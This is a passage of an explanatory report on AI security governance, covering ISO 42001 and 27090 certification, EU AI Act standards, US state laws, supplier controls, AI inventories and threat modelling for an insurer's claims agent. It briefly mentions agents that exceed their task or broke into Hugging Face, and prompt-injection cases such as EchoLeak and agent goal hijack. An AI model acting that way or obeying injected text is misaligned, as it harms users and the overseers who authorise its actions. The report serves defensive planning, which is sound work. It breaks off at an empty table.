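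Manimbo and Sigman report that companies with ISO 27001 often move faster because they can adapt their existing risk process, audits and reviews. They suggest adding AI specialists to an existing security or privacy committee, and interviewing each member of staff once about several standards. Sharing procedures saves time but does not give the people who run them the right knowledge. A security team that is good at finding unused accounts may still not notice that a chatbot treats one group of customers badly.

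### ISO/IEC 27090 on attacks against AI systems

Neither management-system standard gives detailed guidance on prompt injection or data poisoning. ISO and IEC published that guidance separately on 14 October 2026, as ISO/IEC 27090, *Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems*. It is for organisations of all types and sizes that develop or use AI systems. According to its official scope, it describes the consequences of AI-specific threats throughout a system's life, and ways to detect and mitigate them.

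ISO sells the full text, but its summary is public, and *ISO/IEC 27090*, a page from the company IsecT, describes the contents. The standard covers at least a dozen kinds of attack. They include:

- poisoning of data or models;
- evasion;
- membership inference, and model inversion, which reconstructs training data from a model's answers;
- theft of a model;
- attacks through prompts or outputs.

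Each attack has about a page describing it, its possible effects on the organisation, and how to detect and mitigate it. A separate clause covers how mitigations affect one another and the threats. This is useful because one control can weaken another. For example, detailed logs give a thief more to steal. One annex maps attacks to the life cycle stages and system parts they affect. Other annexes cover AI versions of conventional attacks, and federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data.

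ISO 27090 gives each attack a page, which cannot replace a detailed test plan, although the standard has a long list of references to research and practical advice. It is guidance, so no auditor can certify a company against it. A supplier that advertises "ISO 27090 certification" is claiming something the standard does not provide for.

IsecT criticises the standard for focusing on deliberate attacks and largely ignoring accidents, design flaws and insiders. If that is right, it would offer little help with Air Canada's wrong answer or with an agent that goes beyond its task when no attacker is involved. The standard also doesn't cover criminals' use of AI against others or the use of AI for defence.

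The three documents are most useful together. The retailer can use 27090 to identify attacks on its chatbot, enter them in the risk assessment that 42001 requires, and rely on its 27001 controls for accounts, keys and logs. If it needs an extra control, such as a limit on which outside documents the chatbot can read, it can add that control to its Statement of Applicability.

### Standards for particular steps

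ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risk and builds on ISO 31000, the general standard for risk management. ISO/IEC 42001 refers readers to 23894 for advice on how to manage AI risk. A comparison by NIST shows that 23894 covers leadership, assigning roles and resources, and communication, as well as risk assessment. ISO/IEC 27005 gives similar guidance on information security risk.

ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) provides a method for the impact assessment. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) explains that it covers an individual AI system, while 42001 covers all the AI activities that an organisation manages. A company cannot get a certificate for following 42005. Another comparison by NIST, based on a draft of 42005, lists steps for assigning responsibility, approving an assessment, recording it and reviewing it later. An assessment is easy to ignore if nobody has to approve it.

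ISO/IEC 27091 covers privacy and is a companion to 27090. An organisation should check the current stage of 27091 in ISO's catalogue before citing it in a contract. ISO/IEC 42006 sets the rules for certifiers that audit a company against 42001.

### The certification audit

The National Standards Authority of Ireland (NSAI) certifies companies against 42001 and publishes an outline of its process. It first asks how complex and sensitive the company's AI systems are and how far they depend on outside suppliers. It bases the length of the audit on the number of employees involved in the AI life cycle, then adjusts it for factors such as high-risk uses and regulated sectors. A small company with one agent that can move large sums therefore starts with a short audit, and the adjustments have to add enough time to cover the agent's risk.

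The audit has two stages. In the first, the auditors read the documents, check the scope, management's commitment and the design of the controls, and tell the company about any gaps. In the second, they examine whether the company has put the system into practice and whether it works. For the retailer, they might choose a recent change to the chatbot and ask to see its risk assessment, test results and approval. The people who decide on certification do so independently. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), a certificate is usually valid for three years, with a surveillance audit each year. After that, the company has to be recertified.

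The company pays its certifier, which creates a conflict of interest. ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), therefore forbids certifiers from advising their 42001 clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. Certifiers also may not carry out these clients' internal audits, even under another name, or outsource the certification work.

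Each auditor needs at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI. The rules for lead auditors are stricter and require experience of three ISO 42001 audits, but until the end of 2027, three ISO 27001 audits can count instead. A certificate may therefore come from a team whose leader had mostly audited conventional security.

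Auditors may not see all of a client's confidential material, such as source code or raw data. Before the audit, the certifier has to ask whether the client will withhold any of it. If the certifier decides it can still do an adequate audit, it may go ahead. Otherwise the audit has to wait until the two sides agree on access.

The scope determines which parts of the company the certificate covers. Manimbo and Sigman say the scope states the company's role and the function its AI supports, and names the AI systems and components included. The retailer could obtain a certificate that covers its system for predicting shoe demand but not its refund chatbot. It could then truthfully call itself certified, although no auditor had looked at the chatbot, the system most exposed to attackers.

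### Does a certified company have secure AI?

A supplier might answer a customer's security questionnaire by attaching its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The certificate shows that an outside auditor found a working management system within the stated scope, but not how often an attack on the supplier's chatbot would succeed.

*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* explains that ISO/IEC 42001 governs an organisation's processes, not the placing of a specific system on the market. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), a preprint on AI that controls physical equipment, states that the standard does not certify the safety or security of a deployed system. The preprint proposes keeping the auditor's finding and adding a separate assessment of the system itself, and applies this approach to a documented Cruise robotaxi incident.

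ISO/IEC 42006, which sets the rules for certifiers, requires the certificate to state that it does not authorise the company to label its products, processes or services. Audit teams must know about AI concepts, risk assessment, data quality and bias, and about information security where it applies. The required competences do not include attacking a model, so a customer should not assume that the auditors tried to.

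As with the AI RMF, a company can meet every requirement with a weak limit. An auditor might question a criterion of only 20 attack attempts before launch, but could not point to a higher figure in the standard. The standard's definition of a control notes that controls may not always have the intended effect.

Annual surveillance audits also cannot keep up with a model that its provider updates every few weeks. Under the management system, the company should assess significant changes as they happen, but between audits a customer has to trust that it does.

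EchoLeak illustrates the difference between a sound process and a system's resistance to attack. Researchers found the gap in Microsoft's link filter by attacking Copilot, and an auditor reading policies, test records and approvals would probably have missed it. A good management system could still have helped afterwards by ensuring that someone received the researchers' report, had the authority to act on it and checked the repair.

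The best argument for certification is that a company is more likely to maintain clear authority, internal audits and corrective action when it knows that an outsider will check every year. These practices are meant to address organisational failures, which contribute to many failures in AI security. OpenAI, for example, missed several warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

Certifiers make larger claims. NSAI promises better risk management, readiness for new regulation and a competitive advantage. It also says certification "ensures systematic identification and mitigation" of ethical, security and other problems. An audit can show that a company looks for such problems systematically, but it can't guarantee that the company mitigates them. Manimbo and Sigman report that companies with visible AI governance win customers faster and meet less resistance in sales. This is plausible,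 since a certificate can replace part of a long questionnaire, but they give no figures. Both Schellman and NSAI also sell the audits.

Schellman's own advice supports a narrower claim about 42001, which Manimbo and Sigman describe as the backbone of governance. For more technical assurance, they recommend adding a scheme from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. They also mention AIUC-1, a framework for AI agents that combines governance with technical tests. Outside the certification business, *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* contrasts 42001 with a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, which gives detailed criteria for examining an individual system, including its safety and security.

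It will take time to learn whether certification reduces incidents. *LAAF* calls even the evidence on adoption thin, because accredited certification began only in 2024–2025. Companies certified in 2024 will not reach their first recertification until 2027. To measure the effect on incidents, researchers would have to compare certified companies with similar uncertified ones. A simple comparison could mislead, because careful companies are probably more likely to seek certification, and companies with better monitoring may report more incidents.

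An architect who receives a supplier's certificate should first check that its scope names the product on offer. The certificate must also identify the version of the Statement of Applicability it is based on, so the architect can ask for that version. The supplier has to make its necessary controls available to interested parties "as appropriate", which leaves it some room to refuse. The architect should then ask for the results of recent attack tests on the product, including the version tested and how many attempts were made and succeeded. If the supplier has a certificate but no such tests, the architect should treat the product's resistance to attack as unknown and limit what the product can access.

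## Which frameworks does the law require, and where do they overlap?

No law in the EU or the United States requires every company to follow the NIST AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001. A company may still need to follow one of them to fulfill a contract, sell to a government or meet a regulator's expectations.

If the retailer promises a business partner that it will keep an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, losing the certificate is a breach of contract, and the partner can claim whatever remedy the contract provides. Similarly, a supplier that runs a system for a US federal agency has to meet the controls the agency selects from the SP 800-53 catalogue, but it doesn't have to follow the catalogue in its work for private customers.

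Regulators that supervise banks and insurers can also set expectations without a new law, because they examine firms regularly. Monitaur, which sells AI governance software, writes that US insurance regulators have piloted a four-exhibit tool for evaluating insurers' AI, and that a nationwide rollout is planned for November 2026. An insurer that already keeps an inventory and test records for the AI RMF would probably find such an examination easier.

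Supervisors' guidance can leave gaps too. Monitaur reports that SR 26-2, a US supervisory letter on how banks manage the risks of their models, excludes generative AI and AI agents. If so, putting a chatbot through the usual model review may not satisfy a bank's examiners, who could still assess it under rules on security or suppliers. Monitaur sells a product to fill this gap, so its claim is worth checking against the letter.

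Legislators can also give a company a legal defence if it follows a framework, as Texas does, or make a standard the easiest way to show compliance, as the EU does.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act's main security requirement, set out in the European Union's *Article 15*, is that high-risk AI systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their life cycle. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 15*, which is not legally binding, the instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the metric used. The system should cope with errors, faults and inconsistencies, and it needs protection against attacks such as data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples (the inputs used in evasion) and breaches of confidentiality. The summary does not name prompt injection, but the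 same duty would reasonably cover an attack that changes what a system does.

The duty falls on the provider, the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A company that uses someone else's system is a deployer and has other duties, such as following the instructions for use. The retailer's refund chatbot is probably not a high-risk system. A model that scores job applicants is high-risk because the Act's Annex III lists hiring as a sensitive use. The vendor has to comply with Article 15 if the retailer buys such a model as a finished service, but the retailer has to comply if it builds its own.

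The 2026 Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act, postponed these duties. Article 15 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, 16 months later than planned. It applies from 2 August 2028 to AI in products, such as toys, that already come under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

The Article does not specify what level is "appropriate". Its second paragraph covers how to measure accuracy and robustness but doesn't mention cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in both Article 15 and the corresponding rules for general-purpose models. The law gives a provider no more help than the AI RMF in choosing between 300 and 3,000 attack attempts. The EU intends technical standards to supply the missing detail.

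### How a standard earns a presumption of conformity

The European Commission can ask the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write a harmonised standard, meaning one that supports a law. Once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system built to it meets the legal requirements it covers. An authority can still challenge this presumption of conformity with evidence. A provider can comply in another way, but then it has to show that its method satisfies the law.

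An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give a company the AI Act's presumption of conformity. That presumption depends on the standard being cited in the Official Journal under the Act, which is a separate step from its adoption by CEN. The standard also differs in purpose, because an organisation using it sets its own objectives and risk limits, whereas the Act sets requirements for products that people may need protection from.

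CEN and CENELEC have therefore written a separate standard, EN 18286, for the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires of providers. According to the law firm CMS, "quality" in the draft meant compliance with regulation and the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, not customer satisfaction. The requirements apply to providers of any size, wherever they are based. A company can build them into a quality system it already has, such as one for medical devices. Smith writes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the standard is intended to give a presumption of conformity with Article 17. It would not give one for Article 15, so a provider with an excellent quality system would still have to show that its product resists attack.

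EN 18286 is no longer a draft (drafts of European standards carry the prefix "prEN"). CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July 2026 and described it as the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, although iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), had marked it "Not Harmonized" in June. A guide by the software vendor Lumenova AI, updated after the standard was published, reported that the Official Journal had not yet cited it, so no presumption of conformity was available. Digital Policy Alert (2026), a tracker of technology regulation, lists the standard as in force from 14 October, but the presumption still depends on the citation. A provider should check for the reference in the Official Journal before relying on the standard.

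The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is further behind. It went out for comment on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after that stage was due, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026). The German comment period ran until 15 July, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026) by DIN, the German standards body. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* says the draft covers organisational and technical measures against the attacks relevant to Article 15, including poisoning and evasion, and provides objective criteria for deciding on technical solutions. These criteria could make it clearer to providers what counts as "appropriate". DIN notes that the draft does not cover conventional cybersecurity, so providers will need another source, such as ISO/IEC 27001, for matters like passwords and backups.

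### ETSI's baseline for all AI systems

A third European body, ETSI, already has a finished security standard, EN 304 223, which it adopted on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces the document to guidelines by the British and American cybersecurity agencies and to a British government code of practice.

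ETSI's standard covers AI systems in general, so it suits both the retailer's refund chatbot and its CV tool. Its intended use excludes only systems built purely for research that nobody will deploy. The standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. For instance, developers and operators shall publish a policy on how outsiders can report vulnerabilities, and they should use independent security testers. A company that claims to follow the standard must meet the requirements, but no general law obliges it to make that claim. The standard's entry in the Estonian catalogue lists no directive or regulation behind it.

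| Document | Status | Presumption of conformity with the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published, and adopted by CEN | None |
| EN 18286, quality management | Published in July 2026 | For Article 17, once the Official Journal cites it |
| prEN 18282, cybersecurity | Draft, sent out for comment in May 2026 | None while it is a draft |
| ETSI EN 304 223, baseline security | Published in December 2025 | None |

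A provider preparing for December 2027 can use ETSI's standard now and compare its work with prEN 18282 when CEN and CENELEC finish it. The final version may differ from the draft, so the provider should leave time for changes.

### Legal credit in Texas and Colorado

Texas gives companies limited credit for following NIST. Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, forbids a short list of practices, such as developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. The state's attorney general enforces the law and must give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing. After that, the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have corrected, and $80,000 to $200,000 for one that a court considers impossible to correct.

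The statute protects a company from liability for a violation it discovers in certain ways, including through complaints, testing (such as red-teaming) and following guidelines from state agencies. An internal review also counts if the company "substantially complies" with the most recent version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another nationally or internationally recognised framework for managing AI risk. ISO/IEC 42001 might qualify, but the statute does not name it.

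Law firms describe this defence differently. Haynes Boone calls it a safe harbour for companies that follow the NIST profile or a comparable framework. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* limits it to violations that a company discovers itself. The law's wording supports the narrower reading because it mentions NIST only as a condition on internal reviews. A company that followed the profile but learned of a violation from the attorney general's letter would have a weak claim to the defence.

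The defence applies only to claims under this statute. If an attacker used prompt injection to extract customers' addresses from the retailer's chatbot, the Texas defence for following NIST would not protect the retailer from claims under other laws. The statute also specifies the "most recent version", so a company that wants the defence has to keep up with NIST's revisions.

Colorado has removed a similar advantage. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that under the state's 2024 act, companies using AI for important decisions could show reasonable care by running a risk programme consistent with the NIST AI RMF. LawFuel lists ISO/IEC 42001 as an alternative. The governor signed a replacement act on 14 May 2026, and Byte Back (2026) notes that it gives companies 60 days to correct violations instead of the old defence. The attorney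 general can refuse this period to a company that broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), mentions neither NIST nor ISO. It applies to technology that materially influences decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. If the retailer's CV tool rejected an applicant in Colorado, the retailer would have 30 days to explain the tool's role in plain language. If the applicant asked, it would also have to offer, to the extent commercially reasonable, a review by a trained person with the authority to change the decision. It would have to keep records for at least three years. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

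A company that built a NIST programme for the old Colorado act has lost the defence that act offered, but its test results and change records can still help it answer the attorney general in Colorado or Texas. The Texas attorney general can ask for the metrics a company uses to evaluate its system, the system's known limitations and the monitoring after launch.

### Control over suppliers in five documents

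The documents overlap most clearly on ordinary management tasks, such as controlling suppliers. The table compares how five documents would apply to the retailer if it built its own CV tool on a model from an outside company. The right-hand column shows where each document goes furthest beyond the others.

| Document | What it asks about suppliers | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| AI RMF, Govern 6 | Policies for risks from other companies' software and data, and a plan for when these fail | Attention to whether a supplier's product infringes intellectual property or other rights |
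| CSF 2.0, GV.SC | A programme that runs from checks before signing to monitoring during the contract | A ranking of suppliers by importance, and a plan for the end of the relationship |
| SP 800-53, SR family | A supply-chain plan, supplier reviews and agreements on notification | Technical checks of where a component came from and whether anyone has tampered with it |
| ISO/IEC 42001, A.10 | A clear division of responsibilities with suppliers and partners | Attention to the organisation's own customers, to whom it is a supplier |
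| AI Act, Article 25 | A written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its parts | A legal duty to settle what information, technical access and help the provider will get |

The retailer does not need five separate supplier programmes. It could keep one file for the model's supplier and use it as evidence for all five documents:

- the name and version of the model, and the systems that use it;
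- the security checks made before signing, with their results and the name of the person who accepted the remaining risk;
- the contract, including duties to report incidents, announce changes and supply documentation;
- a dated record of each later review;
- a plan for running the hiring process without the model.

For SP 800-53, the retailer would then add to the file a record of how it checked that the model's files were genuine. For Article 25, the contract has to be specific enough for the retailer to meet its own duties under the Act. A clause promising "reasonable cooperation" may not get the retailer the test results it needs for Article 15. The Act exempts most suppliers of free, open-source components from this agreement, but not the makers of general-purpose models, so the retailer will have to check some parts alone.

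Contracts cannot move every risk to the other party. The Colorado law voids any clause that would compensate a developer or deployer for liability from its own part in unlawful discrimination, but still allows insurance. The retailer could not use such a clause to make the model's supplier pay for discrimination the retailer caused.

ETSI asks for more AI-specific evidence than any of the five. Developers and operators must rerun evaluations on the released models they intend to use, so the supplier's test report is not enough. An operator that chooses a poorly documented model must justify the choice in writing (for example, by saying that no other supplier exists) and share the explanation with users. Developers must also publish cryptographic hashes of the model components they release. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

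Hashes and signatures can't rule out malicious software. LiteLLM's second malicious release, for example, carried a genuine signature. The required retest could reveal a problem, but a test of the CV tool's scores might not catch software that steals passwords. The retailer would also need to restrict what the new version could reach on its network.

### Can anyone measure the gaps?

Overlap makes compliance cheaper, but five documents can set similar requirements for supplier contracts and still leave the same attack uncovered. In *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, Madhavan and colleagues (2025) tried to measure such gaps. They audited the NIST AI RMF, a risk toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator and the EU's self-assessment list for trustworthy AI. They scored the security concerns they found in each document, partly by how far the document left them unaddressed.

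Scores of this kind depend heavily on the reviewers' judgement. A lenient reviewer could decide that Measure 2.7 of the AI RMF, on security and resilience, covers prompt injection, while a strict one could count prompt injection as a gap because the framework gives no test for it. How finely the reviewers divide the concerns also matters, since splitting one missing topic into five makes a document look worse. The study predates the more detailed draft Cyber AI Profile and the outline of the first overlay.

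The study is therefore more useful as a list of possible weaknesses than as a measurement. The percentage of concerns a framework leaves unaddressed doesn't measure how likely an attack is to succeed or how well a company that follows the framework has protected itself. The retailer would learn more by listing the threats to its own CV tool and noting which document gives its engineers an instruction they can carry out for each one.

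## How does an enterprise find its AI systems and map the threats to them?

A company can list threats only to the AI systems it knows about, and it probably does not know about all of them. Employees sign up for chatbots without asking, suppliers add AI features to software the company already uses, and staff connect agents to their own mailboxes. An inventory, recommended in Govern 1.6 of the AI RMF, lists these systems in one place. The architect can then choose which ones need a full assessment and work out what could go wrong with each.

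### How common is unapproved AI?

The best figures from 2026 on "shadow AI", the use of AI tools without the employer's approval, come from surveys by companies with a commercial interest in the subject. BlackFog, which makes software to stop data theft, surveyed 2,000 employees in the UK and the US. *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (Williams, 2026) reports that 86% of them used AI tools for work at least weekly and 49% used tools their employer had not approved. Of those using unapproved tools, 58% relied on free versions. With a free account, the employer usually has no contract with the supplier and no way to see or delete what staff have typed.

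Lenovo, which sells computers and IT services, paid for a larger survey that found a lower figure. It covered 6,000 full-time employees in 12 countries, all at organisations with at least 1,000 workers. According to HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*, more than 70% used AI every week, and up to one-third did so without oversight from the IT department.

The surveys covered different countries and asked different questions, so the gap between them is weak evidence of a trend. Employees may also not know which tools are approved, or may not admit to using unapproved ones. Someone who uses four unapproved chatbots counts once in either figure, whether they paste in public information or a customer list, so a company needs its own count of tools and leaks.

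### Where to look

No single search finds everything, so the security team has to combine several.

| What the team is looking for | Where it can look | What it may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unapproved chatbots | Web traffic logs, browser extensions, expense claims | Use on personal phones |
| AI features in purchased software | Suppliers' release notes, administrators' settings, contract renewals | Features that a supplier switches on without notice |
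| Employees' agents | Permissions granted to outside services, access keys, connector settings on laptops | Agents that use an employee's own login and look like the employee |
| Systems built in-house | Cloud bills, code repositories | Experiments on a personal account |

Checking the permissions is especially important. For example, web traffic logs might not have shown an attack through the ShadowLeak flaw, but the list of outside services with access to company mailboxes would have included ChatGPT.

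Agents also add new items to the inventory. OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), part of a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, quotes Shankar Krishnan of the security company PromptArmor, who names connectors, skills and plugins. A skill is a packaged set of instructions that an agent loads for a particular task. It is simplest to list all three in the inventory entry for the agent that uses them.

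The team should also ask staff which AI tools they use, and promise not to punish them for answering. If the team then blocks a popular tool without offering a replacement, some staff will probably use AI on their phones instead, where the company can see less.

### What an entry contains

Suppose an insurer has built a claims agent. The agent reads claimants' emails, looks up customer records, drafts replies, sends them and approves payments of up to $5,000. Its entry in the inventory might look like this:

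| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of claims |
| Purpose | Answer claimants and settle small claims |
| Data | Claimants' emails; customer records with addresses, bank details and medical notes |
| Model and version | A language model rented from an outside provider, with the provider's version label and the date of the last change |
| Tools | Customer lookup, email sending, payment approval |
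| Permissions | Can read every customer's record, email any address, and approve up to $5,000 per payment without a person |
| Supplier | The model's provider and the maker of the agent software |

The permissions field should record what the system can do, which may be much more than it needs. The claims agent needs one customer's record at a time, but the insurer has given it an account with access to all of them. The agent's owner may not know this, so someone should check the entry against the database's settings.

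### Sorting the entries

A large company may find hundreds of AI systems, more than it can examine closely. Three questions help sort most of them: Can text from outsiders reach the model? Can the system read confidential data? Can it act or send data out without a person's approval? If all three answers are yes, the system has what Willison calls the lethal trifecta and should get a full assessment. So should any system whose mistakes could seriously harm someone, whatever the answers.

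| System | Outside text | Confidential data | Acts alone | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar checker for public web pages | No | No | No | An inventory entry and the standard rules |
| Meeting summaries in purchased video software | Yes, from guests | Yes | No | A short review |
| Tool that scores job applicants | Yes | Yes | No | Full assessment, because it affects people's jobs |
| Claims agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Full assessment |

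The company would add an impact assessment for the hiring tool, of the kind ISO/IEC 42005 describes. These thresholds are examples, and a hospital would set stricter ones.

The owner should answer the questions again whenever the supplier announces a change, because a change can make the sorting out of date. For example, if the video software's supplier adds a feature that emails the summary to everyone invited, including the guests, the third answer changes to yes.

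### The AI bill of materials

A software bill of materials lists a program's components. When a component turns out to be dangerous, a company can search its lists instead of asking every team. After the attack on LiteLLM, for example, a company with current lists could quickly have found which of its systems used the package, and which version. The American agency CISA and its foreign partners revised the general list of fields in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). One partner, ASD's ACSC (2026) in Australia, says AI systems may need more fields but should start with the general ones.

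An AI bill of materials also lists the models and datasets. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) proposed about 50 fields in seven groups: the document itself, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. Some are directly useful in an inventory, such as how data moves between components and whether anyone uses customers' data to improve the model. The group considered a field for how independently the system makes decisions, but left it out. An insurer that copies the G7's fields should add this one, because it would help to judge the harm from a compromise.

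All the G7's fields are voluntary. Friedman and Leiserson (2026) argue in *Driving AI Transparency* that a voluntary list cannot serve as a baseline. They also object that fields like "security controls" are too open-ended for suppliers to fill in consistently. They propose starting with fewer fields, including names, versions, suppliers, licences and a hash or similar check for each model and dataset. This would make bills of materials from different suppliers easier to compare, but would omit some of what an architect wants to know.

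A closed model, which the supplier runs on its own computers without releasing the weights, causes a larger problem. The insurer can record the model's name, version label and supplier, but it can't compute a hash of weights it doesn't have, so it has to trust that the label still refers to the same model. Friedman and Leiserson note that many of the largest commercial models come from suppliers who treat their training data and lineage (the earlier models and datasets used to make a model) as trade secrets. The insurer therefore can't use the bill to check whether the data came from a source later found to be poisoned.

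Friedman and Leiserson recommend recording such gaps as known unknowns. An entry reading "supplier declined to say" is more useful than a blank, which might only mean that nobody asked. A buyer can also ask for less than the full details. In their example, a European company wary of data collected outside a privacy regime asks for a certificate or an outside assessment of that one point.

Even a complete bill of materials lists only a system's components. It would include the claims agent's email tool and database, but not a record of what the agent did with this morning's email. The gap is larger for agents that other software creates for a single task, gives some temporary authority and then deletes.

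### Threat modelling in four steps

Threat modelling starts from the design of one system. In *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, Leath and Huang (2026) write that security teams keep telling them that developers have put agents into production and the threat models have not caught up. A lack of time may be part of the reason. Agentic Threat Modeling, a free playbook, includes a 30-minute version, which would suit systems sorted into the short review. The full exercise has four steps.

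1. Draw the data flows. The team puts every person, program and data store on a page, with an arrow for each movement of data or commands. The drawing should include logs and outside services, which people tend to forget.
2. Mark the trust boundaries. The team goes along each arrow and marks the ones that cross a boundary.
3. List the threats. At each boundary, the team asks what an attacker could send across and what could cross by mistake. It writes each threat as an event with a result, such as "a claimant's email makes the agent send out other people's records". The label "prompt injection" is too vague to test or to put a price on.
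4. State the assumptions. The team writes down what it has taken for granted, who will check it, and which threats to add if it proves false. Agentic Threat Modeling's *Templates* provide a form for this, along with forms for boundaries and data flows.

Who takes part in mapping the threats matters as much as the method, because people in different jobs know about different threats. For example, a security engineer knows how attackers steal passwords, and a claims handler knows how customers cheat.

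### STRIDE, MAESTRO, ATLAS and the OWASP lists

For the third step, a team can use published lists as prompts.

| List | What it helps to find | What a team may miss if it uses nothing else |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Threats to accounts, databases and connections | Attacks that work only on AI, and mistakes without an attacker |
| MAESTRO | Threats to parts of an agent system that people forget | Which of its many threats matter most |
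| MITRE ATLAS | The steps that attackers on AI systems take | Accidents, and loopholes in business rules |
| OWASP list for language-model applications | Common weaknesses in chatbots and assistants | Ordinary intrusions, and problems outside the ten |
| OWASP list for agentic applications | What goes wrong once a model has tools and a goal | Problems with simpler models, such as a fraud score |

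Microsoft developed STRIDE before today's AI systems existed. Its letters stand for spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, calls it a good starting point but says it does not cover data poisoning, agents' unpredictable behaviour or the ways agents affect one another. Augment Code, which sells AI coding tools, adds that STRIDE has no category for threats that persist in an agent's memory.

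These objections are partly right. A false entry in an agent's memory is tampering, and leaked records are information disclosure, so STRIDE can classify most results of an attack. However, a team that had never heard of prompt injection would probably not think of it from the word "tampering". Agents that go wrong without an attacker fit none of the six categories well.

Huang designed MAESTRO to fill these gaps, and the Cloud Security Alliance publishes it. Its original version divides an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying model up to the marketplace where agents interact with users and one another, and lists threats to each. Threats to the monitoring layer, for instance, include attackers feeding false data to the monitoring tools and personal data leaking through dashboards.

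The lists also include many threats that a given team can ignore, such as manipulation of the prices that agents charge. Other threats duplicate those in STRIDE. Bishop Fox's *Taking Maestro in Stride* applied the method to an agent that books flights, and the threat it listed in the model layer was too little computing power to meet demand. A team using STRIDE would also have found this under "denial of service". Huang argues against the older methods but did not test how many threats teams find with each method. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance released a second version for comment, *MAESTRO v2* (2026), which has ten layers in three domains, so teams should note which version their threat model uses.

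MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attackers' aims and techniques, with case studies. A team can use it to check whether anyone has carried out a particular attack before and to break that attack into steps for a test. The team can't look up steps in this way for an agent that exceeds its task on its own, because there is no attacker.

The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) ranks weaknesses in applications built on language models. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the order:

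1. prompt injection
2. disclosure of sensitive information
3. excessive agency (more tools, permissions or independence than the task needs)
4. supply-chain risks
5. data and model poisoning
6. unbounded consumption of computing resources
7. misinformation
8. exposure of hidden context
9. weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, the numerical form in which many systems store documents for retrieval
10. improper handling of outputs

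For this edition, OWASP compared practitioners' opinions with data on thousands of incidents, and the two sometimes differed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third time, although few recorded incidents involve it. Practitioners may be overrating the risk, or victims may not notice the attacks, since one like EchoLeak leaves few signs. According to Michael Bargury of Zenity, which sells security for agents, opinion and incidents agree most clearly on excessive agency. The ranking covers applications in general, so a team should not simply copy it as the priorities for its own system.

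The OWASP GenAI Security Project's companion list, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025), begins with "agent goal hijack", in which an attacker uses hidden prompts to steal data through an assistant. For a single agent like the insurer's, a reasonable order is to go through the drawing with STRIDE, add what the two OWASP lists suggest, and then look up the most serious threats in ATLAS. MAESTRO is more likely to be worth the effort when several agents work together.

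### The claims agent's data flow

The insurer's team draws the flow of a single claim:

1. A claimant sends an email, often with attachments, to the claims mailbox.
2. The agent software adds the email to the prompt, after the system prompt, and sends both to the model.
3. The model asks for the customer's record. The software fetches it from the database and adds it to the prompt.
4. The model drafts a reply, and the software sends it.
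5. If the model decides that the claim is valid and worth $5,000 or less, the software sends the payment system an approval with the claim number, the amount and the bank account. A claims handler decides larger claims.
6. The software logs each step.

Four of these arrows cross a trust boundary.

| Boundary | What crosses it | Why the two sides differ in trust |
|---|---|---|
| A. Incoming email to the agent | Text and attachments | Anyone in the world can write to the mailbox |
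| B. Agent to customer records | Requests for records, and the records themselves | The database holds every customer's data, and the agent reads strangers' emails |
| C. Agent to payment system | Approvals | An approval moves money, and the agent can be wrong or deceived |
| D. Agent to outgoing email | Replies and attachments | Once a message has left, the insurer cannot get it back |

### Six threats to the claims agent

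| Threat | Boundaries | How it happens | What leads the team to it |
|---|---|---|---|
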